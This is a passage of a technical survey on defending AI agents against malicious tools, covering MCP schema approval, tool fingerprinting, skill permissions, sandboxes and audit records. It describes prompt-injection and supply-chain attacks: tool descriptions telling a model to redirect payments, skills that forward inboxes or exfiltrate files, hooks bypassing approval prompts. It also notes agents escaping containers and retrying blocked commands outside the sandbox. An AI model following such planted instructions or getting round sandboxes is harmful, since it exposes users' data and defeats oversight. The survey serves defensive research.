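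The rule compares combinations of arguments because checking each argument separately can miss a change. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and an update makes both optional. A call could already omit either argument, but now it can omit both, which leaves the server to choose the target.

Deciding which arguments are authority-bearing is hard to automate. When Ameur and colleagues tried to identify them by name, a quarter of the arguments they flagged were not authority-bearing, and they found at most 60 percent of those that were. SchemaCaps therefore treats every argument as authority-bearing unless the user's side has marked it harmless. A server cannot supply these labels. If the program cannot determine whether an update adds new values, it asks the user.

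| Update | Do all old calls still work? | Does SchemaCaps ask by default? |
|---|---|---|
| A new optional argument, such as `shell` | Yes | Yes |
| An argument that allowed only "test" now allows "production" too | Yes | Yes |
| The tool starts to accept arguments it does not list | Yes | Yes |
| An optional argument becomes compulsory, with no new values | No | No |
| A new description with the same schema | Yes | No |
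| New code behind the same schema | Yes, as far as the schema shows | No |

### How often the user has to approve again

Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared successive releases and found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those (71 percent) widened the range of values an argument could take or let the tool accept undeclared arguments.

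Most of these widenings were probably harmless, since the default rule counts every argument. When the researchers judged the arguments by hand, they confirmed at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an authority-bearing argument. Of the 84 changes the name-based method had flagged, 62 came from two packages and none from the official reference servers. The researchers did not choose the servers at random, so these figures do not give a rate for MCP servers in general.

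The next table compares how often four rules would have asked for a new approval of an existing tool:

| Rule | New approvals | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the input schema and descriptions | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema only | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ask only if some old calls no longer work | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as authority-bearing | 645 | 0 |

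SchemaCaps requires approval 46 percent less often than a pin on the input schema, mainly because it ignores changes that only restrict a tool. It requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, which accepts all 412 widenings. All four rules would also require approval for the 907 tools that were new in a release.

Reducing the number of prompts matters because people who see many may stop reading them. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests over 21 months encourage users to approve automatically, and they have not tested how many of these requests users would find unnecessary. The total covers all 39 servers, so a user with a few servers would see fewer. A host could also combine requests from the same release. For example, one server added the same two arguments to 37 tools at once, which the host could explain in a single prompt.

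SchemaCaps requests approval less often, but this makes some code changes easier to miss. If a publisher changes the handler while also changing the description or narrowing the schema, pinning the whole definition would trigger a new approval request, whereas SchemaCaps would keep the existing approval. Its rule also ignores instructions hidden in descriptions.

Existing products do not apply such a rule. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, toolkits and scanners, and none of the six whose behaviour they could determine requires a new approval when a tool's input schema widens. VS Code, for instance, derives a tool's identifier from its name, so the approval still applies after the change.

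### What the Coq proof covers

Coq is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ameur and colleagues used it to prove that the rule holds over a series of updates. Suppose a tool goes through the schemas *S*₀, *S*₁ and so on up to *S*ₙ, and every step passes the test. Then:

*V*(*S*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ *V*(*S*₁) ⊆ *V*(*S*₀)

A publisher therefore cannot use many small updates to gain a power that one large update would have revealed. The proof also covers when the program may check arguments one at a time instead of in combination. Another result, about the tool's real effects, assumes that the server never does more than the approved arguments permit.

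The proof assumes that each step has passed the test correctly. It does not cover the program that compares schemas, which the researchers could only test. On 330 artificial updates that added new powers, an earlier version of the rule wrongly kept the approval in 27 cases. After two corrections, the rule made no such mistake on these updates or on another 333. It also asked for a new approval on 46 percent of the updates that added no powers, though the artificial mix may not resemble real updates.

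In a demonstration, a server changed its behaviour without changing its schema. The attack succeeded against every rule in the comparison, including the pin.

### Recognising a tool by its answers

A tool's behaviour can change even if its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 59 tools from 16 public MCP servers for eleven weeks, with each server pinned to an exact version. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. Another three changed after a reinstallation, because their toolkit accepted a range of versions of another package and the newer version formatted error messages differently. The seventh was a tool that recommends Amazon documentation, and within 55 days its answers no longer resembled the originals. The study found no evidence of malice in any of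 these changes.

They propose to check a tool's identity by its answers:

1. When somebody approves the tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test inputs from its schema and stores the answers. For the text cleaner, these might be untidy passages and their cleaned versions.
2. Before a later use, it secretly selects some of the inputs and calls the tool again.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and compares each new answer with the stored one.
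4. If the answers differ too much, ProbeID refuses to confirm the tool's identity. The host can then block the call or ask the user.

Each comparison gives a difference *d* between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different). With *m* test inputs, the tool's overall distance is the average:

*distance* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ) ÷ *m*

For a single tool, the permitted distance above its normal variation is:

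*tolerance* = √(ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*m*))

Here *δ* is the accepted probability of a wrong decision. With *δ* = 0.05, the tolerance is about 0.24 for 32 inputs and 0.06 for 512. More inputs allow a stricter test, but each one requires another call to the tool.

Chen and colleagues first used saved answers from real tools to test whether the method could pick out the right tool among eight impostors with copied descriptions. It chose correctly in 95.6 percent of cases, whereas methods that used only the descriptions did about as well as guessing. When it failed, an impostor had given the same answers as the real tool on every test input.

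The researchers then replaced some of the tools on four servers with versions that returned wrong values, and had an agent complete 16 tasks using those servers. Without ProbeID, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, it did so in 9, and the share of wrong answers among the calls they could check fell from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. In a control run with no replaced tools, ProbeID refused no calls. The benchmark rated task success at 100 percent in every condition, so its score did not reveal that the agent had used false data.

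All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One answered questions about data the agent had created earlier, but the test inputs referred to data that did not exist. The other tool's schema allowed only seven different test inputs, and none triggered the change. More calls with the same inputs would not have exposed either tool.

Small changes can also fall within the tolerance, which is 6 percent for 512 inputs. In a further study, a replacement that gave different answers to 5 percent of inputs passed for 14 of 22 local tools, even with the full set of inputs. For tools that always give the same answer to the same input, a simpler test that requires exact matches needs fewer calls.

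ProbeID cannot distinguish a legitimate change from a harmful one. A bug fix that changes the answers can fail the test, and somebody then has to approve the tool again and record new answers. The harmful text cleaner built by Kan and colleagues would pass, because it returns correctly cleaned text while sending passwords elsewhere. A tool that was already harmful when ProbeID recorded its answers would also pass.

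The test also has to run the tool. A full check can take minutes on a slow remote server, and if the tool places orders, each test input could place a real order. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the checks to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox.

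## Can each tool be given only the permissions it needs?

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. Limiting a loaded tool's access has an advantage over checking its code, because the limit can hold even if nobody notices that the code has changed. If the text cleaner cannot open a network connection, its harmful second version cannot send passwords to a stranger.

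### The subset rule

The simplest way to apply the principle at admission is to compare two lists of capabilities, which are kinds of access such as reading files or using the network. Let *R* be the set of capabilities a tool requires, and *P* the set the agent may use. The tool may load only if:

*R* ⊆ *P*

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) builds this rule into a registry from which agents fetch tools while they run. Suppose an agent may only read files, so *P* = {read files}. The honest text cleaner needs no permissions, so its *R* is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the tool loads. If a later version requires network access, *R* = {network} is not a subset of *P*, so the registry rejects it. The rule applies only if someone has defined *P* for the agent.

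The subset rule keeps a tool within the agent's permissions, but those may be much broader than the tool needs. A programming agent usually has network access, so the text cleaner that requests network access would load. Least privilege would mean refusing that request, because cleaning text doesn't require a connection.

The rule also depends on *R* being accurate. A text cleaner that declares no permissions but opens a network connection still passes the comparison. To stop it, the host has to block undeclared access while the tool runs.

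### What skills can do

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) estimated the capabilities of skills and compared them with those their authors had declared. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, leaving out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used. A language model read each skill's files and listed the capabilities for which it found evidence.

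| Capability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Read passwords or keys | 13% |
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |

Shell access matters most because a skill that can run commands can usually use them to reach files and the network. These skills could therefore reach more than the other rows show.

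Most skills with such capabilities showed no sign of malice. The scanner flagged 338 skills (5.4 percent) as malicious or suspicious, and about a third of the threats it found were openly published hacking tools. It rated 1,621 skills as high or critical in exposure, a measure of how much damage their access could do, but classified 1,306 of these as benign. Reviewers read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had classified as benign and found no missed threats. A marketplace that screened only for malice would approve all 1,306, although a mistake or a later takeover could make any of them dangerous.

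The researchers also had an agent run nearly every skill once in a sandbox. They recorded shell commands for only 518 skills, about one in twelve. A single run uses few of a skill's functions, so 518 is probably an undercount. The scan's 50 percent, however, includes commands that a typical user may never trigger.

Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody has independently tested its labels. When the researchers rescanned 89 skills, the scanner gave the same verdict on whether they were malicious for 84 percent of them. The capability shares are better read as estimates.

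### What authors declare

The skill format has one field for listing tools, `allowed-tools`. Pandey and colleagues could read the header of 6,061 skills, and only 770 of these (12.7 percent) declared any tools. They compared these declarations with the capabilities they had found:

| Declaration | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the skill can do | 457 | 59% |
| Lists something the skill has no evident use for | 304 | 39% |
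| Matches | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 157 skills had both errors. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access, and most often listed file reading unnecessarily. ClawHub's authors filled in the field almost twice as often as skillsmp's, but 88 percent of their declarations were incomplete, compared with 31 percent on skillsmp.

The comparison excludes access to passwords and environment variables because the field has no terms for them. Authors can mention special requirements in a separate note of up to 500 characters. Agent Skills' *Specification* gives network access as an example, but a host cannot reliably enforce free text.

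Even a complete and accurate `allowed-tools` list would not restrict which tools the agent can use. The specification defines it as a list of pre-approved tools and marks it as experimental. According to Claude Code's *Extend Claude with skills*, the agent may use the listed tools without asking permission until the user's next message, and can still call every other tool under the user's normal settings. Suppose a text-cleaning skill lists only the tool for reading files, but its instructions also tell the agent to run a command. The agent can still run the command, perhaps after asking the user. If the skill also lists the shell, the agent doesn't have to ask.

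An incomplete list can therefore mislead a reviewer, but it leaves the confirmation prompts in place. An excessive list, like those of the 304 skills in the table, removes prompts for tools the skill does not need. Users therefore cannot rely on the list as a limit in Claude Code or in Anthropic's Agent SDK, which ignores the field.

Researchers who studied phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite pattern, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Those platforms enforce permissions, so an app stops working properly if its developer forgets to request one it needs. But a skill works just as well if its author leaves the field empty.

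Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field does restrict the agent, by removing tools while a skill is active. Skill authors can use it to prevent mistakes, but it doesn't protect users from a malicious author, who can omit it. The restriction ends when the user sends their next message. The field is also not part of the shared skill format, and uploading a skill that contains it to claude.ai fails.

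### Checking each tool call

In *SkillGuard*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an Android-style permission system for skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the capabilities the skill needs and whether to allow each one, deny it or ask the user. The manifest can also include conditions, such as limiting file access to the current project.

SkillGuard enforces the manifest through a hook that runs before each tool call. The hook works out which capability the call needs, then checks it against the manifest, the host's default rules and any approvals the user has given. Shell commands are harder to classify because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. A second language model reads the command and any scripts it refers to, and predicts what access they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

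In one test, an attacker added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step ran a script that sent the document to the attacker's server. Editing documents requires reading and writing files, so the manifest allowed both, but it did not allow sending data to the web. SkillGuard therefore blocked the script without needing to check whether the backup was genuine.

The full test used 50 skills, each with one attack disguised as part of the skill's normal work and one inserted without disguise. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the clean versions of the skills. The table shows the results without and with SkillGuard.

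| Host and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | User's task completed | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 | +42% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 | +92% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 | −43% |

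With SkillGuard, successful attacks fell overall from 108 to 58 out of 300. All the lost tasks were on Codex, where Pan and colleagues suspect that some manifests lacked a permission needed for a legitimate step. They measured task completion on skills containing disguised attacks, so the results do not show how often SkillGuard would disrupt clean skills.

SkillGuard increased token use, the amount of text the models process, by 24.7 percent on average. Its effect on running time depended on how the agent responded to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop, which saved time, while Codex usually looked for another way to proceed.

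These results assume an honest manifest, as when someone tampers with a good skill but leaves its manifest alone. A malicious author could declare whatever access the attack needs, and a user or marketplace would then have to notice that the skill's purpose didn't require it.

SkillGuard also acts only on the agent's calls. If the agent calls `clean_text` on an MCP server, the hook can check that call but does not control what the handler does afterwards.

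### Confining the MCP server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) places the limit around the handler instead. The server's developer supplies a manifest of general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves the details, such as which folder and which web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a type of sandbox, and blocks all other access. The server's code does not have to change.

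Since existing servers have no such manifests, the researchers had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers, for about 17 cents each. They asked the developers of 96 servers to judge the drafts, but most did not reply. They report that 80.9 percent of the drafts were correct, a figure based on only about 21 developers' verdicts, 17 of them positive.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The drafts matched 28 of these exactly. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and in 23 of them the draft lacked a capability the researcher had included. Such an omission is safer than an unnecessary permission, but it may stop part of the server from working until someone corrects the manifest. The evaluation did not measure how often agents would fail at ordinary tasks for this reason.

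AgentBound stopped attacks that needed a forbidden file or address, but not those that stayed within the server's permissions:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A server reads the user's login key and sends it away | Blocked; without network access the server could read the key but not send it, and without file access it could not read it |
| A Google Maps server sends requests to an attacker's address | Blocked |
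| A weather server does the same | Blocked |
| A clock tool's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | Not blocked |
| An attacker slips commands into a server's database queries | Not blocked |
| Ten servers from a public security challenge | Six blocked, three not blocked, one blocked only in part |

Containers added little delay, roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond for each operation afterwards.

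This approach would also limit the damage from the harmful update to the text cleaner, if the server runs on the user's machine. The new handler could still alter the text it returns, but it could not read the user's passwords or place an order online. The user cannot put a remote server in a container and can limit only what the agent sends to it.

### Misusing access that a tool needs

The main objection to permission systems is that a tool can do harm with access it needs, as in the confused deputy problem. SkillGuard failed to stop a skill for sending email that included an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. Forwarding needs the same permissions as ordinary sending, so the manifest allowed it. Another skill had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only the permissions for normal editing.

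Narrower permissions can prevent some of this misuse. A mapping tool needs network access, but it may need to reach only one address. AgentBound stopped the altered Google Maps server because the user had approved access only to Google's address. Pan and colleagues recommend similar limits for SkillGuard but have not tested them.

Limiting which network addresses a tool can contact would not stop the email attack if the forwarded messages went through the same email service as the legitimate ones. The host would also have to restrict the recipients. The redirected cryptocurrency payment has the same problem, since the payment service was permitted and only the recipient was wrong. Limiting destinations would not help with the altered document, because the harm comes from its wording.

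Another approach is to restrict where data may flow. A tool may need both to read a password and to use the network, but with both permissions it can leak the password. Pandey and colleagues found this combination in 397 skills. By another measure, 628 skills combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces review such combinations by hand. A host could also let a tool read a password and use the network, but block it from sending the password anywhere except the service the password belongs to.

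Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, make the limit depend on the user's request. One real skill, `deep-work`, records periods of concentrated work and draws a graph of them. When a user asks only to see the graph for the past week, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect the user's command history. Sending the report would be acceptable if the user had asked for it. Their rule for a single action is:

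*excessive* = *sensitive* AND (*not authorised* OR *unnecessary*)

An action is authorised if the request covers the operation, the data's source and destination, and any side effects. An action is unnecessary if the agent can complete the task without it. SkillScope tests this by rerunning the task with the action removed.

Using this method, the researchers found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6 percent. A manual check of a sample suggests that about 94 percent of these findings are correct. Written instructions caused excessive actions in 5,541 of the skills and code did so in 1,498; some skills had both. That share is far below the seven in ten skills with an elevated capability in the study by Pandey and colleagues, partly because most skills with powerful access have a use for it. The two studies also used different samples and methods, so the gap does not exactly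 measure legitimate use.

SkillScope can rewrite a skill so that the agent takes a sensitive action only when the task calls for it. In a test on 95 skills, this reduced excessive actions from 472 to 54, and the legitimate tasks still worked. But the method depends partly on the agent following the new instructions, and in some of the remaining cases the agent overlooked them. Rewriting a skill is therefore less dependable than using a container, which blocks access whatever the model does, but it can catch misuse that a container would permit.

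### Who has to approve the permissions

More precise permissions require somebody to make more decisions. With AgentBound, a server's developer can put a fixed web address in the manifest, so nobody has to enter it at each start. But if a tool works with a different folder each time, the user has to approve the folder at every start. SkillGuard lets the user approve an action once or for the whole session. A session approval keeps the original conditions, so permission to edit files in one project does not extend to the rest of the disk.

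Even so, there could be many prompts. In a sample of 1,260 skills, Pan and colleagues classed about three-quarters of the permissions that skills needed as "dangerous" or "system" level, meaning somebody should decide on them explicitly. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings, and doubt that repeated warnings would be enough. The `allowed-tools` field reduces the number of prompts, but only by letting the skill's author choose which ones the user never sees.

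Neither permission system has been tested with ordinary users. In the AgentBound tests, one tester gave all the approvals. The SkillGuard tests automatically approved every request that the manifest covered. Pan and colleagues therefore regard their results as a minimum, since a real user might refuse a suspicious request. But their design also asks the user about capabilities missing from the manifest, and a user who approves these requests without reading them could let through attacks that the tests blocked.

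Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could instead summarise for the user what each skill can do, with supporting evidence, when it is installed. They have not tested whether these summaries would lead to better decisions.

Tools that need few permissions are the easiest to manage. With an empty manifest, the text cleaner could run without any permission prompts. If a later version requested network access, the user would see a prompt for the first time and have good reason to question it, because removing spaces doesn't require the internet.

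## How well does a sandbox contain loaded code?

A sandbox enforces a tool's permissions while the tool runs. How well it works depends first on where the host runs the tool, because an operating system applies its rules to whole processes and cannot give one function less access than the rest of the program.

### Inside the host's process or outside it

Code in the host's process is the hardest to contain. A host used for programming needs the user's files, a network connection, and a key for the model provider's service. A text cleaner loaded as a Claude Code mod runs inside that process, so the operating system lets it use all three. It also shares the host's memory, so it may be able to interfere with the host's checks, such as approval prompts.

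A tool in a separate process has its own memory and exchanges messages with the host. The host can stop it without stopping itself, and the operating system can apply rules to it alone. But somebody has to set those rules, and until then a local MCP server can access everything the user can.

### Four kinds of enclosure

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts agent sandboxes by whether the boundary lies in the kernel that all programs on the machine share, in a language runtime, or around a separate kernel. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest, though a badly configured virtual machine can expose more than a well-configured container.

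| Enclosure | What separates the code from the rest of the machine | Approximate start-up time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Rules enforced by the shared kernel | 6 to 30 milliseconds | Claude Code and Codex on the user's machine |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network, on the shared kernel | 300 milliseconds, or over 10 seconds if the files are not ready | Codex in the cloud, AgentBound |
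| WebAssembly module | Its own memory, and only the functions the host supplies | Under 1 millisecond if already compiled | Wassette |
| Small virtual machine | Its own kernel, on virtual hardware | 100 milliseconds or somewhat more | E2B, Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel |

**Operating-system restrictions.** The kernel compares each request from a process with a list of permitted files and connections. macOS has a built-in framework for this, Seatbelt, and Linux hosts often use bubblewrap. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a sandbox of this kind for agents on Linux. It ran a trivial command in about 6 milliseconds, 5 more than without a sandbox. They report about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and about 300 for a Docker container without administrator rights.

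These start-up delays matter because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. For 30 commands, starting a new Docker container each time would add about nine seconds in total, while Sandlock would add less than a fifth of a second. An MCP server usually keeps running between calls, so its start-up time hardly matters.

Once running, the database program Redis was as fast in Sandlock as with no sandbox, while in Docker it reached about 76 percent of that speed. Inspecting each network message lengthened a round trip from 20 to 55 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Sandlock passed all ten basic checks of its rules. However, Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they recommend small virtual machines for hostile code on machines that many customers share.

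**Containers.** A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the machine's kernel with other containers. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine with read-only files by default, a list of approved network addresses, and none of the host's passwords.

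The 300-millisecond figure applies when the container's image, the files it starts from, is already on the machine. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container whose image was not on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready with three large Python packages, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a saved copy of a container that had already loaded one of the packages took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

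Storage can be a bigger burden than time. In *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which describes environments for training agents to use computers, each fresh Docker environment took 12.3 seconds to launch and used 6.6 gibibytes of disk space. Sharing unchanged data between copies cut this to 1.7 seconds and 12.5 mebibytes. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in bursts but keep their memory in between, so even idle sandboxes take up memory.

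A WebAssembly module can affect the outside world only through functions that the host provides. WASI is the standard set of these functions. According to WASI's *Security*, a component that receives no network function cannot open a connection, even if the host process can. This makes WebAssembly the main exception to the rule that code inside the host is hard to contain.

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents a system that lets running agents fetch WebAssembly tools from a registry. Each tool starts with no access. In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent had to ask the user to approve a web page's domain before it could use a tool to fetch the page. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, a research system that runs programs written by the model and gives them a single function for calling services, so every outside effect passes through one checkpoint.

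In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026), a complete WebAssembly call took 0.26 to 0.40 milliseconds with a stored compiled module and about 5.5 milliseconds without one. In *Kirin* (2026), WebAssembly's slowest starts were five times faster than Docker's. File access is a weak point, since going through WASI slowed execution in *Roadrunner* (2025). The greater burden is on developers, who must rewrite existing MCP servers to run them in Wassette, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

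**Small virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the program that runs the virtual machine before it reaches the user's system. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, leave out most of the usual virtual devices to start quickly. *Tracekit Box* runs every agent job in its own microVM using Firecracker, which Amazon also uses to run its customers' code. Wang and Zheng put Firecracker's start-up time at about 100 milliseconds.

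Even a strong sandbox fails if the agent can take over the program that enforces its rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which can run OpenClaw and other agents, therefore keeps a supervisor separate from the sandbox. The sandbox can reach the network only through the supervisor, which checks each connection and adds passwords where needed. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Airlock*, putting the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor's hardware isolates from each other and from the host computer.

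On a test board, Airlock worsened file performance and the delay for small network messages by less than 15 percent, but it cut network capacity by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks, which rarely move large amounts of data.

### What the main hosts isolate by default

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that is off by default. When turned on, it confines shell commands, including any script that a skill has the agent run as a command, but it does not confine outside code that arrives by most other routes. To contain that code, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside an isolated environment.

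| Loaded code | Default settings | Built-in sandbox on | Whole host in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill script run as a shell command | User's full access | Confined | Confined |
| Local MCP server | User's full access | User's full access | Confined |
| Plugin hook or background monitor | User's full access | User's full access | Confined |
| Mod | Runs inside the host | Runs inside the host | Confined together with the host |

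According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the outer enclosure can be a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program still in beta. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced the runtime to confine any process, including an MCP server, without the overhead of a container. None of these can contain a remote MCP server, because it runs on its operator's machines.

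The built-in sandbox limits writing much more than reading. A sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and needs approval to connect to each new network domain. But it can read almost the whole disk, including saved passwords, unless the user blocks specific files or turns on a broader read restriction.

Codex restricts the commands it runs, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits. By default, they have no network access and can write only within the active workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

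For MCP tools, OpenAI describes approvals instead. Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool whose own annotations declare it destructive. This helps when a file-deleting tool is labeled accurately, but someone who wrote a harmful text-cleaning tool would leave that declaration out.

Both companies also run agents on their own machines. Codex's cloud containers have network access and any configured secrets during setup. Before the agent starts work, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off network access. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that limit network access to a list of permitted addresses, and the user's GitHub token is stored outside the virtual machine.

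Defaults matter because many people never add a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 percent of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### How agent sandboxes have failed

Some failures come from configuration. If a component of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, the host by default runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also try to rerun it outside. If an earlier rule allows that command, the retry runs without a prompt. A stricter setting forbids these retries.

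Until version 2.1.285, however, the settings file in a project folder could cancel a user's ban on such retries. It could also redirect sandboxed traffic to a different proxy (the program that checks network connections), bypassing the user's list of permitted domains. Anthropic had changed both behaviors by October 2026. The user's ban now holds, and a project can no longer choose the proxy when a user or administrator has locked the network rules.

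Other failures come from flaws in the sandbox itself, as with Java's. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy checked a website's name but not the address it pointed to, so a permitted name could give a command access to services on the user's own machine. The proxy now normally refuses such connections. It still doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the permitted list.

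Agents themselves have escaped containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations and software bugs. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of several escapes during training.

The third cause is a trusted component outside the sandbox. Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious Claude Code hook bypassed the approval prompt and hidden instructions then made the agent send out the user's files. A sandbox around shell commands would not have confined the hook. OpenClaw had a related problem when it looked for a tool's files outside its sandbox.

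A confined program can also write a file that an unconfined program later trusts. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the settings, hooks and skills that the host loads. The separate sandbox runtime protects fewer of these files on its own. On Linux, it lists the files to protect when it starts, so it can miss project files created later. Anthropic advises users to block the remaining settings files themselves and to review what an unattended session has changed.

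### What stops working inside a sandbox

Isolation can break legitimate tools. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect from inside it, even to a permitted address, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, several common cloud tools fail when they check a server's identity. Users can exempt these programs from the sandbox, but they then run with the user's full access.

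Sandlock fared better in a small test. Python, Node.js and two common build and testing tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng leave a systematic study of compatibility to future work.

Researchers have measured how much sandboxes slow agents down far more often than how many tasks they cause agents to fail. *CUA-Sandbox* compares agents' success in Docker with their success in its own lighter environment, but not with their success outside a sandbox. The closest evidence is that Codex could no longer complete some tasks under the SkillGuard permission system. But SkillGuard checks an agent's calls and does not enclose its code, so this result is poor evidence about containers or virtual machines.

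### A text cleaner and an email tool

A sandbox can prevent nearly all the harm a text-cleaning tool could do, because the tool needs only the text. If it runs as a WebAssembly module with no access to files or the network, even a harmful version could do little more than waste processor time until the host stopped it, or return altered text, which could include instructions to the model.

An email tool needs the network, the mailbox and some way to log in. The table is based on the strictest sandbox in which each tool could still work.

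| Harmful action | Text cleaner | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated files | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send data to an attacker's server | Blocked | Blocked, if the tool can reach only the mail service |
| Steal the mailbox password | Blocked | Blocked, if a program outside the sandbox holds it |
| Forward private messages to a stranger | Blocked | Possible through the permitted mail service |
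| Delete messages | Blocked | Possible, if the login allows it |
| Return misleading text to the model | Possible | Possible |

The email tool can use a password without receiving it. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine inserts the real password into requests to exact, approved addresses and removes it from the replies. *WASM sandbox*, documentation for the agent IronClaw, describes a similar arrangement for WebAssembly tools. Claude Code can also mask passwords, but only for confined shell commands, so it would not mask the password for an email tool on a local MCP server.

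Hiding the password prevents its theft but not its misuse. If the tool sends the mail service a request to forward the whole inbox, the proxy adds the password as usual, because the request goes to an approved address. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. Abdollahi and colleagues say Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of permitted services.

Splitting the work reduces this risk. Wang and Zheng's design lets a developer divide a task into stages with different access. One stage could summarise incoming messages without a network connection, and another could send replies without access to the mailbox. Harmful instructions in a message could still mislead the first stage, which could not send anything itself but could pass misleading text to the second.

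## Can anyone tell afterwards which code ran?

An agent's transcript, its saved list of messages and tool calls, usually doesn't show which code ran. It contains the call the model made and the text the tool returned. When the text cleaner built by Kan and colleagues secretly placed an order, the transcript showed one ordinary call. A transcript also doesn't identify the version of the handler. If a publisher admits that version 2 of a tool was harmful, a user whose agent called the tool last month cannot tell from the transcript which version ran.

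### A record of one call

The sample record below is for a call in which the harmful second version of the text cleaner runs as a local MCP server, reads the user's login keys and sends them to a stranger. All the values are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor hash | `a41f…`, same as approved | Whether the model read the description that the user approved |
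| Handler hash | `9c07…` | Which code ran |
| Dependencies | Three packages, each with its version and hash | Whether the tool used a package that later proved harmful |
| Approval | By Maria, on 3 November, for handler `52be…` | Who approved the tool, when, and which version |
| Arguments | The untidy meeting notes | What the tool received |
| Sandbox policy | None | What the code could have reached |
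| Files and network | Read the login keys; sent 4 kilobytes to an unknown address | What the code did besides answering the model |
| Result | The tidy notes, no error | What the model received |

A transcript would contain only the arguments and the result, which look normal. The full record shows that the call ran code Maria had not approved, and that this code contacted an unknown party. A host that compared the hashes of the approved and current handlers before the call could have blocked it. The record is most useful when the hashes match, for example when the approved version was itself harmful.

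The host cannot fill in every field. A handler doesn't report its own file and network access, so a sandbox or a monitor in the operating system has to record it. If the text cleaner ran on a remote server, the user's host could not compute the handler's hash, so it would have to accept the hash the operator reported or mark the field as unknown.

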